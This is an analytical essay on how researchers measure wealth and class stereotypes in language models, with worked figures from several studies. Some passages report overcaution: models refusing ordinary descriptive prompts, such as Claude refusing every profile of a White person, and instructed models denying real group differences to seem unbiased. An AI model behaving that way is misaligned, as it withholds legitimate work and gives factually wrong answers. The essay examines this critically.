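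If the formula applies to the averages, no model does worse than chance. The lowest of the 24 scores becomes 0.675, for marital status in Llama 2, and GPT-2 replaces BERT as the best model overall. If the researchers did average sentence by sentence, the printed scores may be correct, but they are not evidence of bias against any group. Falcon scored 0.396 on sentences about "these people" and similar phrases, which name no group, and 0.400 on sentences about women and men. The low scores would then mostly reflect how strongly each template's wording makes a model favour one list or the other. This problem does not affect the PAR gaps between groups, which do not depend on the EquiLexi score.

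### Where zero lies

The study uses two reference points for an unbiased PAR. In the ideal model and the EquiLexi score, it is 0.5. Elsewhere, Arzaghi and colleagues compare each group with the neutral level, the PAR for phrases such as "they" or "those communities". That level was 0.596 in Falcon, 0.602 in Llama 2, 0.598 in GPT-2 and 0.457 in BERT.

The choice of baseline can change which group appears to be the main target of a stereotype. Llama 2 had a PAR of 0.742 for "Muslim" and 0.433 for "Jewish". Measured from 0.5, the Muslim figure is 0.242 too high and the Jewish figure 0.067 too low, but measured from the neutral level, the gaps are 0.140 and 0.169. The baseline also changes the direction of Falcon's average for the names of non-white women, 0.524, which leans slightly towards poverty when measured from 0.5 and towards wealth when measured from the neutral level.

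The PAR depends on which words are on the lists, so 0.5 is not a natural midpoint. Replacing a common word such as "cheap" with a rare one would change the PAR of every group. The neutral level allows for this because it is calculated with the same lists and templates. But the neutral phrases may not be neutral, since writers often use "those communities" and "these populations" when discussing people in difficulty, which would raise the neutral level.

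In Falcon and Llama 2, the neutral level was between the averages for female and male terms. In GPT-2 it was 0.598, above both the female average (0.584) and the male average (0.550), and in BERT it was below both. Arzaghi and colleagues also write that the neutral level always lies between the two averages, which the GPT-2 and BERT results contradict.

Comparing the groups with each other is the safest way to read the results. In Falcon, "woman" had a PAR 0.334 higher than "man". Both words went into the same templates with the same word lists, so the peculiarities of the lists largely cancel out. This comparison is also closest to the standard, which is that groups be equal. A model with a PAR of 0.9 for every group would meet that standard even though it linked them all with poverty.

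### No comparison with real incomes

Arzaghi and colleagues do not compare any PAR with an income or wealth statistic, but Wang and colleagues compare how often models assigned each class label with real-world proportions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose lower-class 12 percent of the time when a name suggested that a person was Black, 4 percent of the time when it suggested that the person was white, and never for the other groups.

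A supporter of the equal-association standard would say that the 2024 study has no need of such a check, because a real gap gives a model no licence to presume anything. For a lender's model that is a reasonable position. It does limit what the results can tell anyone else, though. The study treats an association that matches the statistics and one that contradicts them as the same fault. In both Falcon and Llama 2, for example, "Asian" had a higher PAR than "White", although Asian households have the highest median income and wealth in the American figures. A reader who knows only the PARs can't tell that this association differs in kind from the one between "Black" and poverty. (Many of the templates also ask how a group is "seen", which is not quite a question about its money.)

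In a small side experiment, Arzaghi and colleagues gave the models a sentence saying that white people are often rich and Black people often poor, ending in "because", and had them continue it. Llama 2 mentioned education, employment and home ownership, then wrote that white households had a median wealth of $100,000 in 2016 and Black households $10,000. That ten-to-one ratio was plausible, since the Federal Reserve's surveys have found a gap of more than six to one ever since 1989. GPT-2 produced a stereotype about lazy white people. The researchers took the contrast as support for their idea that more capable models show more bias because they reproduce their training data more faithfully. But some of what Llama 2 reproduced was information about the wealth gap and its causes, which a user might well want.

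The standard need not forbid a model from reporting real differences in wealth. A model could report the racial wealth gap when someone asks about it and still treat "widowed people" and "married people" alike in a sentence about the property market. PAR measures only whether the model treats groups alike in such sentences, so a model with a good PAR may still be unable to report the wealth gap.

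### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the original test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest is the 2025 study by Arzaghi and colleagues, which used Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 Mini, all from 2024. They turned their sentences into questions with two possible answers, such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with the options "women" and "men". Llama 3.1 gave the stereotypical answer 78 percent of the two options' combined probability, Gemma 2 gave it 81 percent and Phi-3 Mini gave it 71 percent.

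The researchers still call this measure PAR, but the 2024 version names women and measures the probability of "poor", while the 2025 version describes a money problem and measures the probability of "women". These probabilities can differ greatly, just as the share of nurses who are women differs from the share of women who are nurses. So the 78 percent for Llama 3.1 can't show whether Meta's models became more or less biased after Llama 2, but it does show that a strong lean persisted in instruction-tuned models a year newer than those in the first study.

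The main purpose of the 2025 study was to remove the models' lean toward stereotypical answers. An existing technique, which trains a model to give the stereotypical answer less often, overcorrected. It cut Gemma 2's probability for that answer from 81 percent to zero, so the model always picked the opposite. The researchers added a penalty for any difference between the two options' probabilities, and the stereotypical share was then 53 percent in Llama 3.1, 45 percent in Gemma 2 and 49 percent in Phi-3.

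They then checked whether balanced associations led to fairer decisions. In one task, the models learned to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The correction reduced the difference between the shares of men and women whom Gemma 2 placed above that line from 31.3 to 30.3 percentage points. The changes for Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 were about as small. Differences in error rates fell somewhat more. Across three tasks and three measures of fairness, 23 of 27 comparisons improved when the models made the predictions themselves. But in a German credit task, the correction more than doubled Llama 3.1's gap between men and women in predicted credit risk, from 5.0 to 11.8 points.

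This modestly supports the practical argument. Removing nearly all of the measured association made decisions slightly fairer in most cases but left most of the gap in place. One likely reason is that the researchers trained each system on the task's own records, in which men and women already had different outcomes, so the system could learn the gap again from them. Associations might matter more when an employer asks for the opinion of a chatbot that has had no such training, which the experiment did not test.

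*Born With a Silver Spoon?* tested the associations by asking six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, to guess people's professions. Singh and colleagues paired 50 common names for each gender in four groups (Black, White, Hispanic and Indian) with each of the ten richest and ten poorest American cities, which made 8,000 combinations. Another model, Claude Sonnet, then sorted the answers into high-income and low-income jobs with the help of Labor Department lists. The table shows the average share of high-income jobs.

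| Names | Men, rich cities | Men, poor cities | Women, rich cities | Women, poor cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.5% | 60.3% | 77.3% | 55.3% |
| Indian | 90.2% | 57.6% | 64.9% | 48.2% |
| Hispanic | 47.7% | 46.4% | 44.5% | 42.5% |
| Black | 38.7% | 41.3% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

The differences between names are large, and the effect of the city also varies by group. Moving a White or Indian name from a poor city to a rich one raised the share of high-income jobs by between 17 and 33 points, while moving a Black or Hispanic name made almost no difference. A model that followed the equal-association standard would not show this gap between groups.

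The study's text does not always match these figures. Singh and colleagues write that the city changed the results for women far more than for men, by 37.3 percent against 7.4 percent, but in their table the average change is about 10 points for women and 15 for men. They also write that men always got more of the high-paying jobs, but this is not true for Black names in rich cities. A 2025 conference abstract, *Born with a SilverSpoon?*, repeats the main finding about jobs for largely the same models, so it does not extend the result to newer ones.

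For models from late 2025, the nearest evidence comes from *SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study by Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products. The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 240 questions in which the model had to choose between people of two social classes. One question asked whether an employer should hire a working-class or an upper-class person for a job with clients, judging only by first impressions of their clothes. The share of biased answers ranged from 0.42 percent (one answer) for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 33.75 percent for Mistral's small model.

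The questions state each person's class, so they test how a model treats poor people, not which groups it associates with poverty. The low rates also depend heavily on refusals, which Kumar and colleagues count as unbiased. Anthropic's models refused to choose more than 80 percent of the time, and a model that refuses may still assign a much higher probability to one answer than to another.

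## The view that model outputs should match the population

Suppose a city asks a language model to invent 1,000 residents to test a website for food and housing aid. The city needs residents who resemble the people likely to use the site. A model that makes every resident middle-class, whatever their race, meets the equal-association standard, but its residents are useless for the test. In 2023, 30 percent of American households had lower incomes, 51 percent middle incomes and 19 percent upper incomes, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Pew Research Center Reports on Demographic Breakdown of the American Middle Class* (2024).

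Under the population-match standard, the model should assign residents to classes in the same proportions that surveys find, both overall and within each group. The simplest argument is that a description of people ought to be accurate. Another is that if a model describes one group as poorer than another, the description may reflect a prejudice or a census result, and nobody can tell which without a real-world figure. Daniel Wang and colleagues, who collected class labels from 200-word descriptions, make this point about earlier studies that had no such figure.

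The standard also rules out stereotypes that treat everyone in a group alike, because matching the population requires variety within each group as well as differences between groups. About 9 percent of Black Americans live in upper-income households and 45 percent in lower-income ones, so a model fails the standard if it describes every Black person as poor or every Black person as middle-class.

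### Mirroring, exaggerating or balancing reality

Researchers were comparing search engine results with labour statistics before chatbots were widely used. For their 2015 paper *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson took the top 100 Google Image results for a range of occupations and had people label the gender of whoever appeared. They dropped occupations with ambiguous pictures and compared the remaining 45 with Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

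The pictures were fairly close to reality. Women were slightly underrepresented, making up about 45 percent of the people pictured for an occupation with equal numbers of men and women. The pictures also seemed to exaggerate stereotypes a little, showing a larger share of men in male-dominated jobs than actually worked in them, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06).

Kay and colleagues then described three ways to design a search engine. A stereotype model exaggerates the existing imbalance, a reality model reproduces it, and a balanced model shows men and women in roughly equal numbers. For an occupation that is 20 percent female, the pictures might show 10, 20 and 50 percent women respectively. The researchers did not recommend one of the three, but they found a commercial reason to be wary of balance, because people rated results more highly when the pictures matched the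 job's stereotype.

The same options exist for wealth. The population-match standard corresponds to the reality model, and the equal-association standard is closest to the balanced model because it would give every group the same mix of rich and poor people.

### When treating groups alike is a mistake

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Angelina Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that treating groups alike can be an error. One of their questions is which social group was overrepresented among social and human service assistants in 2020, with the options White, Black and neither. A model that always answers "neither" treats the groups alike, but it is wrong whenever a real difference exists.

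They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. To test the opposite skill, they wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half the questions in each set call for a distinction between groups and half do not. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers on the questions that call for a distinction. A second score, contextual awareness, falls when a model draws distinctions where it shouldn't:

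contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none is due)

Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200), or 0.75.

The team tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. Instructing models to be unbiased usually made their difference awareness worse. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could answer that neither sex was.

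None of the eight sets covers income or wealth, but the argument applies to them too. A model that denies the racial wealth gap because someone told it to avoid bias is factually wrong.

The argument for matching the population is weaker for invented people, as Angelina Wang's team recognises. They distinguish descriptive tests, which have a factual answer, from normative tests, which apply a stated value, such as giving equally qualified applicants the same chance of a job. Direct questions about official figures, like those of Plečko and colleagues, are descriptive. In a third kind, which the team calls correlation tests, the prompt leaves open whether the output should show the world as it is or as it should be. Their example is completing "The woman worked as", and a request to describe a Hispanic man is similar. The team wrote no correlation tests because they consider such prompts too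 vague to have a right answer. Their work therefore supports matching the population for factual questions, but not for every story or profile.

### Comparing four models with American income tiers

Daniel Wang, Brignac, Mao and Fang published the most direct test of the standard for class in 2025 and revised it in 2026. They used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command R+. All four models date from 2024, so the results describe an older generation of chatbots.

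For the implicit prompts, they used 100 common men's names and 100 common women's names and ran each five times, for 500 profiles per gender. Each racial group and generation had ten names and 50 profiles. For the explicit prompts, which stated the group, they collected 50 profiles per group. For each race or generation, they ran one prompt about a man and one about a woman 25 times each.

The researchers used a binomial test to compare the share of each class label with a reference share for the same group. The test gives the probability of a result at least as unusual as the observed one if the model had chosen labels at the reference rate. For example, GPT-4o mini labelled none of its 50 explicitly Black profiles upper-class. If each profile had a 9 percent chance of that label, the probability of getting none would be 0.91^50, or about 0.9 percent, so the researchers count the difference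 as statistically significant. The test accounts for chance in the sampling, but it can't show whether a differently worded prompt would have produced the same answers.

A significant difference may still be small, so the study also reports an effect size, Cohen's h:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

where p₁ is the model's share, p₂ is the reference share, and the angles are in radians. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

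The largest effect for any race and class label comes from Claude's explicitly Black profiles. Claude refused 25 of the 50 prompts and labelled 21 of the remaining 25 people upper-class. The study's table lists this as 42 percent, the share of all prompts, but h is calculated from the share of answers, which is 84 percent. The square root of 0.84 is 0.917, and twice the arcsine of that is 2.32. The same steps turn the reference share of 9 percent into 0.61. The difference between the two results, h, is 1.71, more than twice the threshold for a large effect.

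The formula gives more weight to differences near 0 or 100 percent. Going from 50 to 55 percent produces an h of 0.10, while going from 1 to 6 percent produces 0.29. This suits rare labels, where an increase of five percentage points can mean six times as many people.

### What the four models answered

The table shows the percentage of answers with the label "upper-class". In each pair, the first number is for prompts that stated the group, and the second is for prompts that gave only a name. The study does not report its reference shares, so the ones in the table were calculated from its effect sizes.

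| Group | Reference | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 21 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 0 | all refused / 40 | 90 / 20 |
| Black | 9 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 8 | 84 / 15 | 60 / 22 |
| Hispanic | 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 28 | 24 / 16 |
| Asian | 27 | 12 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 15 / 47 | 62 / 42 |

GPT-4o mini almost never chose "upper-class". It never used the label in the 1,000 profiles based on common men's and women's names, where the reference share was 16 to 18 percent. Llama also rarely used it, and labelled every person explicitly described as White, Black or Hispanic middle-class.

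The sampling settings may explain some of these zeros. The researchers set the temperature to 0.7, which favours likely words, and a setting called top-p to 0.9. Top-p keeps only the likeliest words that together account for 90 percent of the probability and discards the others. Suppose a model's probabilities for the three labels exactly matched the reference for Black Americans: 46 percent middle-class, 45 percent lower-class and 9 percent upper-class. The middle and lower labels already add up to 91 percent, so the program would never print "upper-class". With the White reference shares of 55, 24 and 21 percent, all three labels would survive. A model with perfectly accurate probabilities could therefore fail the test and appear to deny that rich Black people exist. (In practice, the description often settles a person's class before the model reaches the label, but the same cut applies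 to each word of the description.)

Claude's result for Black people, which looks like a reversal of the usual stereotype, comes from repeating much the same successful character. All 25 refusals were for Black men, so all the answers describe Black women. Twenty of those women were neurosurgeons and five were engineers. Claude may have repeated this character because its training discouraged unflattering descriptions of Black people. With names typical of Black people, it labelled only 15 percent upper-class, fairly close to the reference.

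The refusals also leave gaps in the comparison. Claude refused all the White prompts and 48 percent of the explicitly Asian ones, and every Asian prompt it refused was about a woman. The study's table still marks Claude's White results as highly significant deviations, although there were no answers to test.

Command R+ labelled 90 percent of explicitly White people upper-class, but it also gave that label to 82 percent of people whose race the prompt did not mention, 86 percent of men and 92 percent of women. The 90 percent is therefore little evidence of how the model treats White people in particular. Its lower figures for Black, Asian and especially Hispanic people are better evidence of a racial difference. The model described most people as upper-class by default, but a small change in the prompt could alter that. When the prompt mentioned a generation, the share fell to 16 percent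 for Millennials and 4 percent for Generation Z.

The strangest result was for Generation Alpha, which the study defines as people born from 2013 to 2023. All of them were children when the models came out, yet Claude labelled 86 percent upper-class and gave most of them jobs such as designer or content creator. It was evidently describing imagined future adults, and no survey could provide data on them for comparison.

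### What the reference adds

GPT-4o mini's lower-class labels show how a reference can change the interpretation of a model's outputs. When the prompt stated the group, the model labelled 38 percent of Hispanic people, 14 percent of Black people, and no White or Asian people as lower-class. The reference figures are 43 percent for Hispanic people and 45 percent for Black people, so the model's figure is close for Hispanic people (h = −0.10) and far too low for Black people (h = −0.70). The model's error is the large difference it shows between two groups that are almost level in the reference. A reader who saw only the model's figures would probably conclude instead that it stereotypes Hispanic people as poor.

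The study's summary scores show that the equal-association and population-match standards can rank models in opposite orders. The stereotype score measures how much the mix of labels differs between groups, with zero meaning no difference. The deviation score is the proportion of binomial tests with a significant result. With explicit prompts, Llama labelled nearly everyone middle-class, so it had the lowest stereotype score for class, 0.061, and the highest deviation score, 0.972 (35 of 36 tests).

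However, the deviation score counts a small but statistically significant difference the same as a huge one, and a larger sample makes small differences more likely to count. The appendix also seems to mistakenly use the men's reference shares to calculate effect sizes for women. For example, GPT-4o mini gives women's names a lower-class label 23 percent of the time, which has an effect size (h) of −0.20 in the main table but −0.11 in the appendix. The men's and women's reference shares differ by only a few percentage points, so this doesn't change the overall findings.

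The results for White names are harder to rely on because the models mostly described people with these names as Jewish. Llama made 24 percent of them rabbis, and Command R+ made 16 percent. GPT-4o mini labelled 44 percent of the people with White names lower-class, but none of the people the prompt called White. Other groups have a similar problem. For example, the models described between 40 and 50 percent of the people with Black names as Muslim.

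### Whether "upper-class" means a high income

Daniel Wang and colleagues took their reference for class from a report by the Pew Research Center (2024), which uses "middle class" and "middle income" interchangeably. Pew divides Americans by household income, adjusted for household size. The middle tier runs from two-thirds of the national median to twice the median, and everyone above it is upper-income.

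Many people would not call everyone in that top tier upper-class. Two well-paid nurses who live together could easily have more than twice the median income, but "upper-class" suggests inherited money, expensive schools and perhaps a certain accent. GPT-4o mini mostly invented graphic designers, teachers and social workers, for whom "middle-class" is the natural label. The lack of upper-class people in its output may therefore reflect the ordinary meaning of "upper-class" as well as a mistaken picture of American incomes.

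The researchers counted the answer "upper-middle-class" as upper-class, which makes the boundary even less clear. Under some definitions, this adds many people to the upper class. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Middle Class Is Shrinking Because of a Booming Upper Middle Class* (2026) puts 31 percent of families in the upper middle class in 2024, and 35 percent above the core middle class when the richest are included. According to Fortune (2026), the institute's upper middle class begins at $133,000 for a family of three, five times the federal poverty line, and ends at $400,000.

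The choice of reference figure can decide whether a model appears badly wrong. Command R+ labelled 42 percent of people with common men's names upper-class. The study's reference figure for men was 18 percent, which gives an effect size of 0.54, a medium effect. A reference figure of 35 percent would give an effect size of 0.15, below the threshold for a small effect.

The definitions also differ in whether their income cutoffs are fixed. Pew's move with the national median, so its tiers measure where a household stands relative to others. A follow-up article, Civitas Outlook's *The Shrinking Middle Class and Booming Upper-Middle Class* (2026), objects that under such a definition, doubling everyone's income would move no one into the middle class. Pew's lower-income group grew between 1971 and 2023 even though its average income rose by 55 percent. A model could have learned either idea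 of class from its training text, and a one-word label does not show which.

Even a single organisation's figures can vary. The reference share of upper-income Asian Americans comes to about 27 percent, but Pew Research Center's *The State of the Asian American Middle Class* (2024) gives 32 percent for 2023. Llama's 10 percent and Command R+'s 62 percent are far from both figures, but the difference could affect whether a model with a closer estimate counts as matching the population.

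These problems mostly affect comparisons of a model's figure with an absolute share. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, because a model that uses "upper-class" narrowly for every group will lower all the figures. If it labels far more Hispanic than Black people lower-class, vague labels are unlikely to explain the difference.

### Whether matching would entrench inequality

The main objection to the population-match standard is that matching an unjust distribution may entrench it. If models describe Black people as rich only as often as they are rich now, readers may come to see the present distribution as natural. Van der Linden and colleagues give the same warning about models that invent workers to match labour statistics. The effect could also grow over time, since companies train new models partly on the output of older ones.

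Kay and colleagues tested whether such outputs can influence beliefs. They asked people to estimate the percentage of women in various occupations, waited two weeks, showed them image results with altered proportions, and asked again. People's estimates moved towards the proportions in the images. Changing the images from all men to all women would raise a person's estimate by about 7 percentage points. The researchers measured the effect immediately after people saw the images, so it may not last, and they studied gender in occupations rather than wealth.

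This supports the objection's assumption that what people see affects what they believe. But people's first estimates in the experiment were already fairly accurate, so accurate pictures would have changed them little, while balanced pictures would have made many of them less accurate. Someone who wants the public to recognise the racial wealth gap has a reason to prefer accurate outputs, while someone who wants children to imagine themselves in well-paid jobs has a reason to prefer balanced ones. The experiment did not test whether either approach reduces inequality itself.

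Daniel Wang and colleagues reply that their reference is descriptive and not a target. They accept that a model's outputs can have an accurate distribution and still contain harmful stereotypes. They also urge caution about the class scores because the reference covers only the United States, while the models' training text includes other countries.

That is a fair defence of the measurement, but the study's vocabulary suggests that models should match the population. It calls any significant difference from the reference "deviation bias" and describes higher scores as greater bias. A developer who tried to reduce that score would be trying to match the population, whether or not the researchers recommend it. Anyone who wants models to match the population needs a further argument, and the best one depends on what the model is used for. The city testing its aid website has a good reason to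 want accurate proportions, which a writer of children's stories may not share.

Angelina Wang and colleagues suggest letting users choose when a prompt leaves the answer open. They give the example of Google's translation program, which offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that does not specify the doctor's gender. A chatbot could similarly offer the city two sets of residents, one matching census proportions and one with the same mix of incomes in every group.

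## The view that a model's association is not a belief

According to the view that a model's association is not a belief, a model that gives "poor" a high probability after "widowed people are" has learned a pattern from its training texts. It has not estimated anyone's income, so a census cannot correct it. The population-match standard instead treats the model's output as a description of people's finances, which a survey can confirm or contradict.

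### A word probability is not a share of people

Falcon's PAR for "woman" was 0.799. As an estimate of the share of women who are poor, this would be absurdly high, since the official American poverty rate is about 10 percent. Neutral phrases such as "these people" had a PAR of 0.596, which, read the same way, would mean that about 60 percent of people in general are poor.

The figure can't be an estimate of this kind because the sentence describes the group as a whole. Suppose 12 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B live in poverty, and writers who compare the two always call A poor and B rich. A model that learned this text perfectly would have a PAR of 1 for A and 0 for B. It would rank the groups correctly, but readers couldn't infer the size of the gap from its numbers.

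At most, a researcher could compare rankings by checking whether the groups with the highest PARs also have the lowest incomes. Even that comparison is unreliable, because if journalists often write about one group's hardship and seldom mention a poorer group, the first group could have the higher PAR.

### "Often seen as"

Many of the templates are about a group's reputation. "Widowed people are often seen as poor" can be true even if most widowed people are comfortably off, so it would have to be tested with an opinion poll rather than income statistics.

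The templates also differ in whose opinion they describe. Arzaghi and colleagues used sentences about how groups "often see themselves", what "most people consider" them to be, and what "banks consider" them to be. Women might think of themselves as well-off while banks think of them as poor. Other versions put the opinion in the past or the future. The published PARs average over all 843 templates, so readers can't tell whether the models responded to these differences. If the probabilities stayed the same whether the sentence mentioned banks or the women themselves, the models were probably reacting only to "women" and "financial".

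*Contextual StereoSet* (2026), a test of how stereotyped answers change with a prompt's context, found that setting a prompt in 1990 instead of 2030 made models choose the stereotyped option more often. This would make sense if the models were reproducing what people of the time might have said, although the facts about some groups have also changed since 1990.

The reputation problem affects only prompts with this kind of wording. A request for a nurse's salary or a person's social class doesn't mention anyone's opinion.

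### A repeated guess is not a distribution

A model that invents one person at a time may be giving its best guess at each person's class, so the counts of its class labels may not be estimates of population shares. Class labels look more like population shares because a researcher can count them.

Suppose 52 percent of a group is middle-income, 28 percent lower-income and 20 percent upper-income, and a model has learned these figures exactly. If it must guess one person's class, "middle" is the best answer, and always giving it will be right 52 percent of the time. Choosing labels at random in the correct proportions would be right less often:

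0.52² + 0.28² + 0.20² = 0.39

If 52 percent of a group is middle-class, a model that has the correct figure and always gives its best guess will label every member middle-class. A model that wrongly puts the share at 95 percent will produce the same output. The count of labels therefore shows only which class the model treats as the most common.

Best guesses can also hide a gap between groups or create a false one. Daniel Wang and colleagues used reference shares for Black Americans of 46 percent middle-class, 45 percent lower-class and 9 percent upper-class. A model with exactly these figures would label every Black person middle-class, and every white person too, because 55 percent of white Americans are middle-class. If its figure for the Black middle class were one point too low and its figure for the Black lower class one point too high, it would label every Black person lower-class,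 and the gap in its output would go from zero to 100 points.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, draw the same distinction between a model's most likely answer and the probabilities it gives to all the answers. The two can differ widely. In a test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o could describe a 70–30 split but could not sample from it.

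This argument works best for outputs that hardly vary, such as the 50 Baby Boomers that GPT-4o mini labelled as middle-class. It doesn't explain why the same model labelled far more Hispanic people than Black people as lower-class.

### What would make it a belief

These arguments show that neither a PAR nor a count of labels is enough to establish that a model has a belief. Some sceptics go further and say that a language model cannot believe anything, because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Keeping track of which statements are true might likewise help a model predict text.

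An economist can offer a person bets to find out what they believe. This is harder with a model because it can't collect winnings, but researchers can inspect the numbers inside a model while it processes a sentence. They often use a probe, a small separate program that estimates from these numbers whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling what a probe finds belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A model can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

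Accuracy means that the probe's readings are mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned. "This group is poor" is too vague to test this, but "the median Black household has less wealth than the median white household" is specific enough. True statements are often also "believed by most Westerners", as Herrmann and Levinstein put it, so a probe may have found popular opinion instead of truth. A test on group finances would need statements on which reputation and statistics disagree. An example is the false statement that Asian households in the United States earn less than white ones, which fits the PARs of Falcon and Llama 2. A probe that accepted this statement would probably be reading an association.

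Coherence means that the readings fit together logically. A model that treats "widowed people are poor" as true should treat "widowed people are not poor" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had been over 80 percent accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, about the same as guessing. Arzaghi and colleagues' negated templates offered a similar test. If Falcon treated women as poor, its PAR for "woman" should have been high with "often" and low with "rarely", but Arzaghi and colleagues averaged the templates, so their results don't show whether it was.

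Uniformity means that the same method of reading the model works across subjects. A probe that learned to recognise true statements about cities, for example, should also work on statements about widows' incomes. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from a study in which the internal pattern for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities.

The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by altering the model's internal numbers. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. For finances, researchers could push "widowed people are poor" towards "false"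 and see whether the model generates higher incomes for widowed people.

The closest evidence on whether models use these associations is weak. When Arzaghi's team trained away most of the stereotyped answers, the models' income predictions barely changed, but those models had also learned from income records. No study seems to have applied all four tests to a claim about a group's finances.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

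Many philosophers think belief requires no particular internal structure. Dispositionalists, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes them, hold that believing something means having suitable dispositions across many actual and possible situations. Some versions include only dispositions to act and to form other mental states, while others include conscious experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a view of this type. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, summarise his view as holding that belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour and related dispositions, whatever the system's architecture.

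Someone who believes that widows are poor will say so when asked, guess low when estimating a widow's income, suggest widows as recipients for a charity, and show surprise at a rich one. A model that only completes one kind of sentence with "poor" has one item from this list. If it also gave widows low incomes in stories and steered them towards cheaper flats, a dispositionalist would have good reason to say that it believed widows were poor. (A version that requires conscious experience would need more.)

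There is some recent evidence that the behaviour of capable models is consistent enough for this. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For each case, they tried to explain all of a model's answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, its supposed degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was:

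logit(probability of "yes") = a + b × logit(z)

Here logit(z) is the logarithm of z / (1 − z), a and b are constants for each question, and b is positive. A higher z therefore always makes "yes" more likely, but the value of z above which "yes" is more likely than "no" differs between questions.

Some of the questions were bets that won 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if an event occurred and lost one point otherwise. These are worth taking if the event's probability is above 33, 20, 10 and 5 percent respectively. The same bets could test a belief about a person's finances. A model with a 15 percent degree of belief that a certain widow lives in poverty should accept the bets that win 9 or 19 points and decline the other two. It should also answer "15 percent" when asked directly for the probability.

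Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions usually put cases in the right order, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In the best models, one directly stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Small models were much less consistent, and their decisions could change when a bet replaced a stated threshold.

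These results weaken the claim that models only have associations. They do not show that any model has a belief about widows or Latino people, because none of the cases concerned a group's finances. The findings for GPT-5.6 also do not apply to a model as old as Falcon. It is also unclear what holds the belief. When Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. A model might therefore start from the same facts about widows in two conversations and reach different conclusions.

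Freedman and Toni found that a language model's stated reasons are a weaker guide to how it decides than its past choices. They had language models choose between two drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes such as safety and efficacy. A simple statistical model based on earlier choices predicted 80 percent of new ones. But the attribute that a language model named as most important was the one that best explained its choice only 61 percent of the time. A language model that invents a low salary for a woman and attributes it to her job may therefore be leaving out the effect of her sex.

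### What a bias score measures

Whether the PAR captures a belief, a reputation or something else is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. This is an old problem in social science. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains it with the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers cannot observe directly and so infer from income, education and other evidence. Income alone is an imperfect measure of status because, for instance, it places a wealthy artist with a low income too low.

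Reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree, is separate from validity. Using 843 templates makes the PAR more reliable because the result doesn't depend on any single wording. But it doesn't show what the PAR measures, a point *BiAxisBias* (2026) makes about bias scores in general. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) notes that a test with poor validity may still work for a different type of bias, while one with poor reliability may rest on a sound idea that needs better execution.

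Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity. The table applies each to the PAR.

| Aspect | A question to ask about the PAR |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the figures look plausible? |
| Content validity | Do the word lists cover financial status and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does the PAR agree with other sound measures of the same thing? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from measures of other things, such as general hostility to a group? |
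| Predictive validity | Does it predict other outputs, such as the salaries a model invents? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do models trained on more stereotyped text have wider gaps? |
| Consequential validity | What happens if developers train models to improve the score? |

The PAR has a weakness in content validity because its poverty list includes "miserable", "cheap" and "unsuccessful", which are not specific to poverty. This causes a problem with discriminant validity, since a model that associated one group with unflattering words of every kind would have a high PAR for that group even if it had no particular association between the group and poverty. Researchers could check for this by replacing both lists with pleasant and unpleasant words unrelated to money. If the groups came out in the same order, the PAR would probably be measuring hostility as much as poverty.

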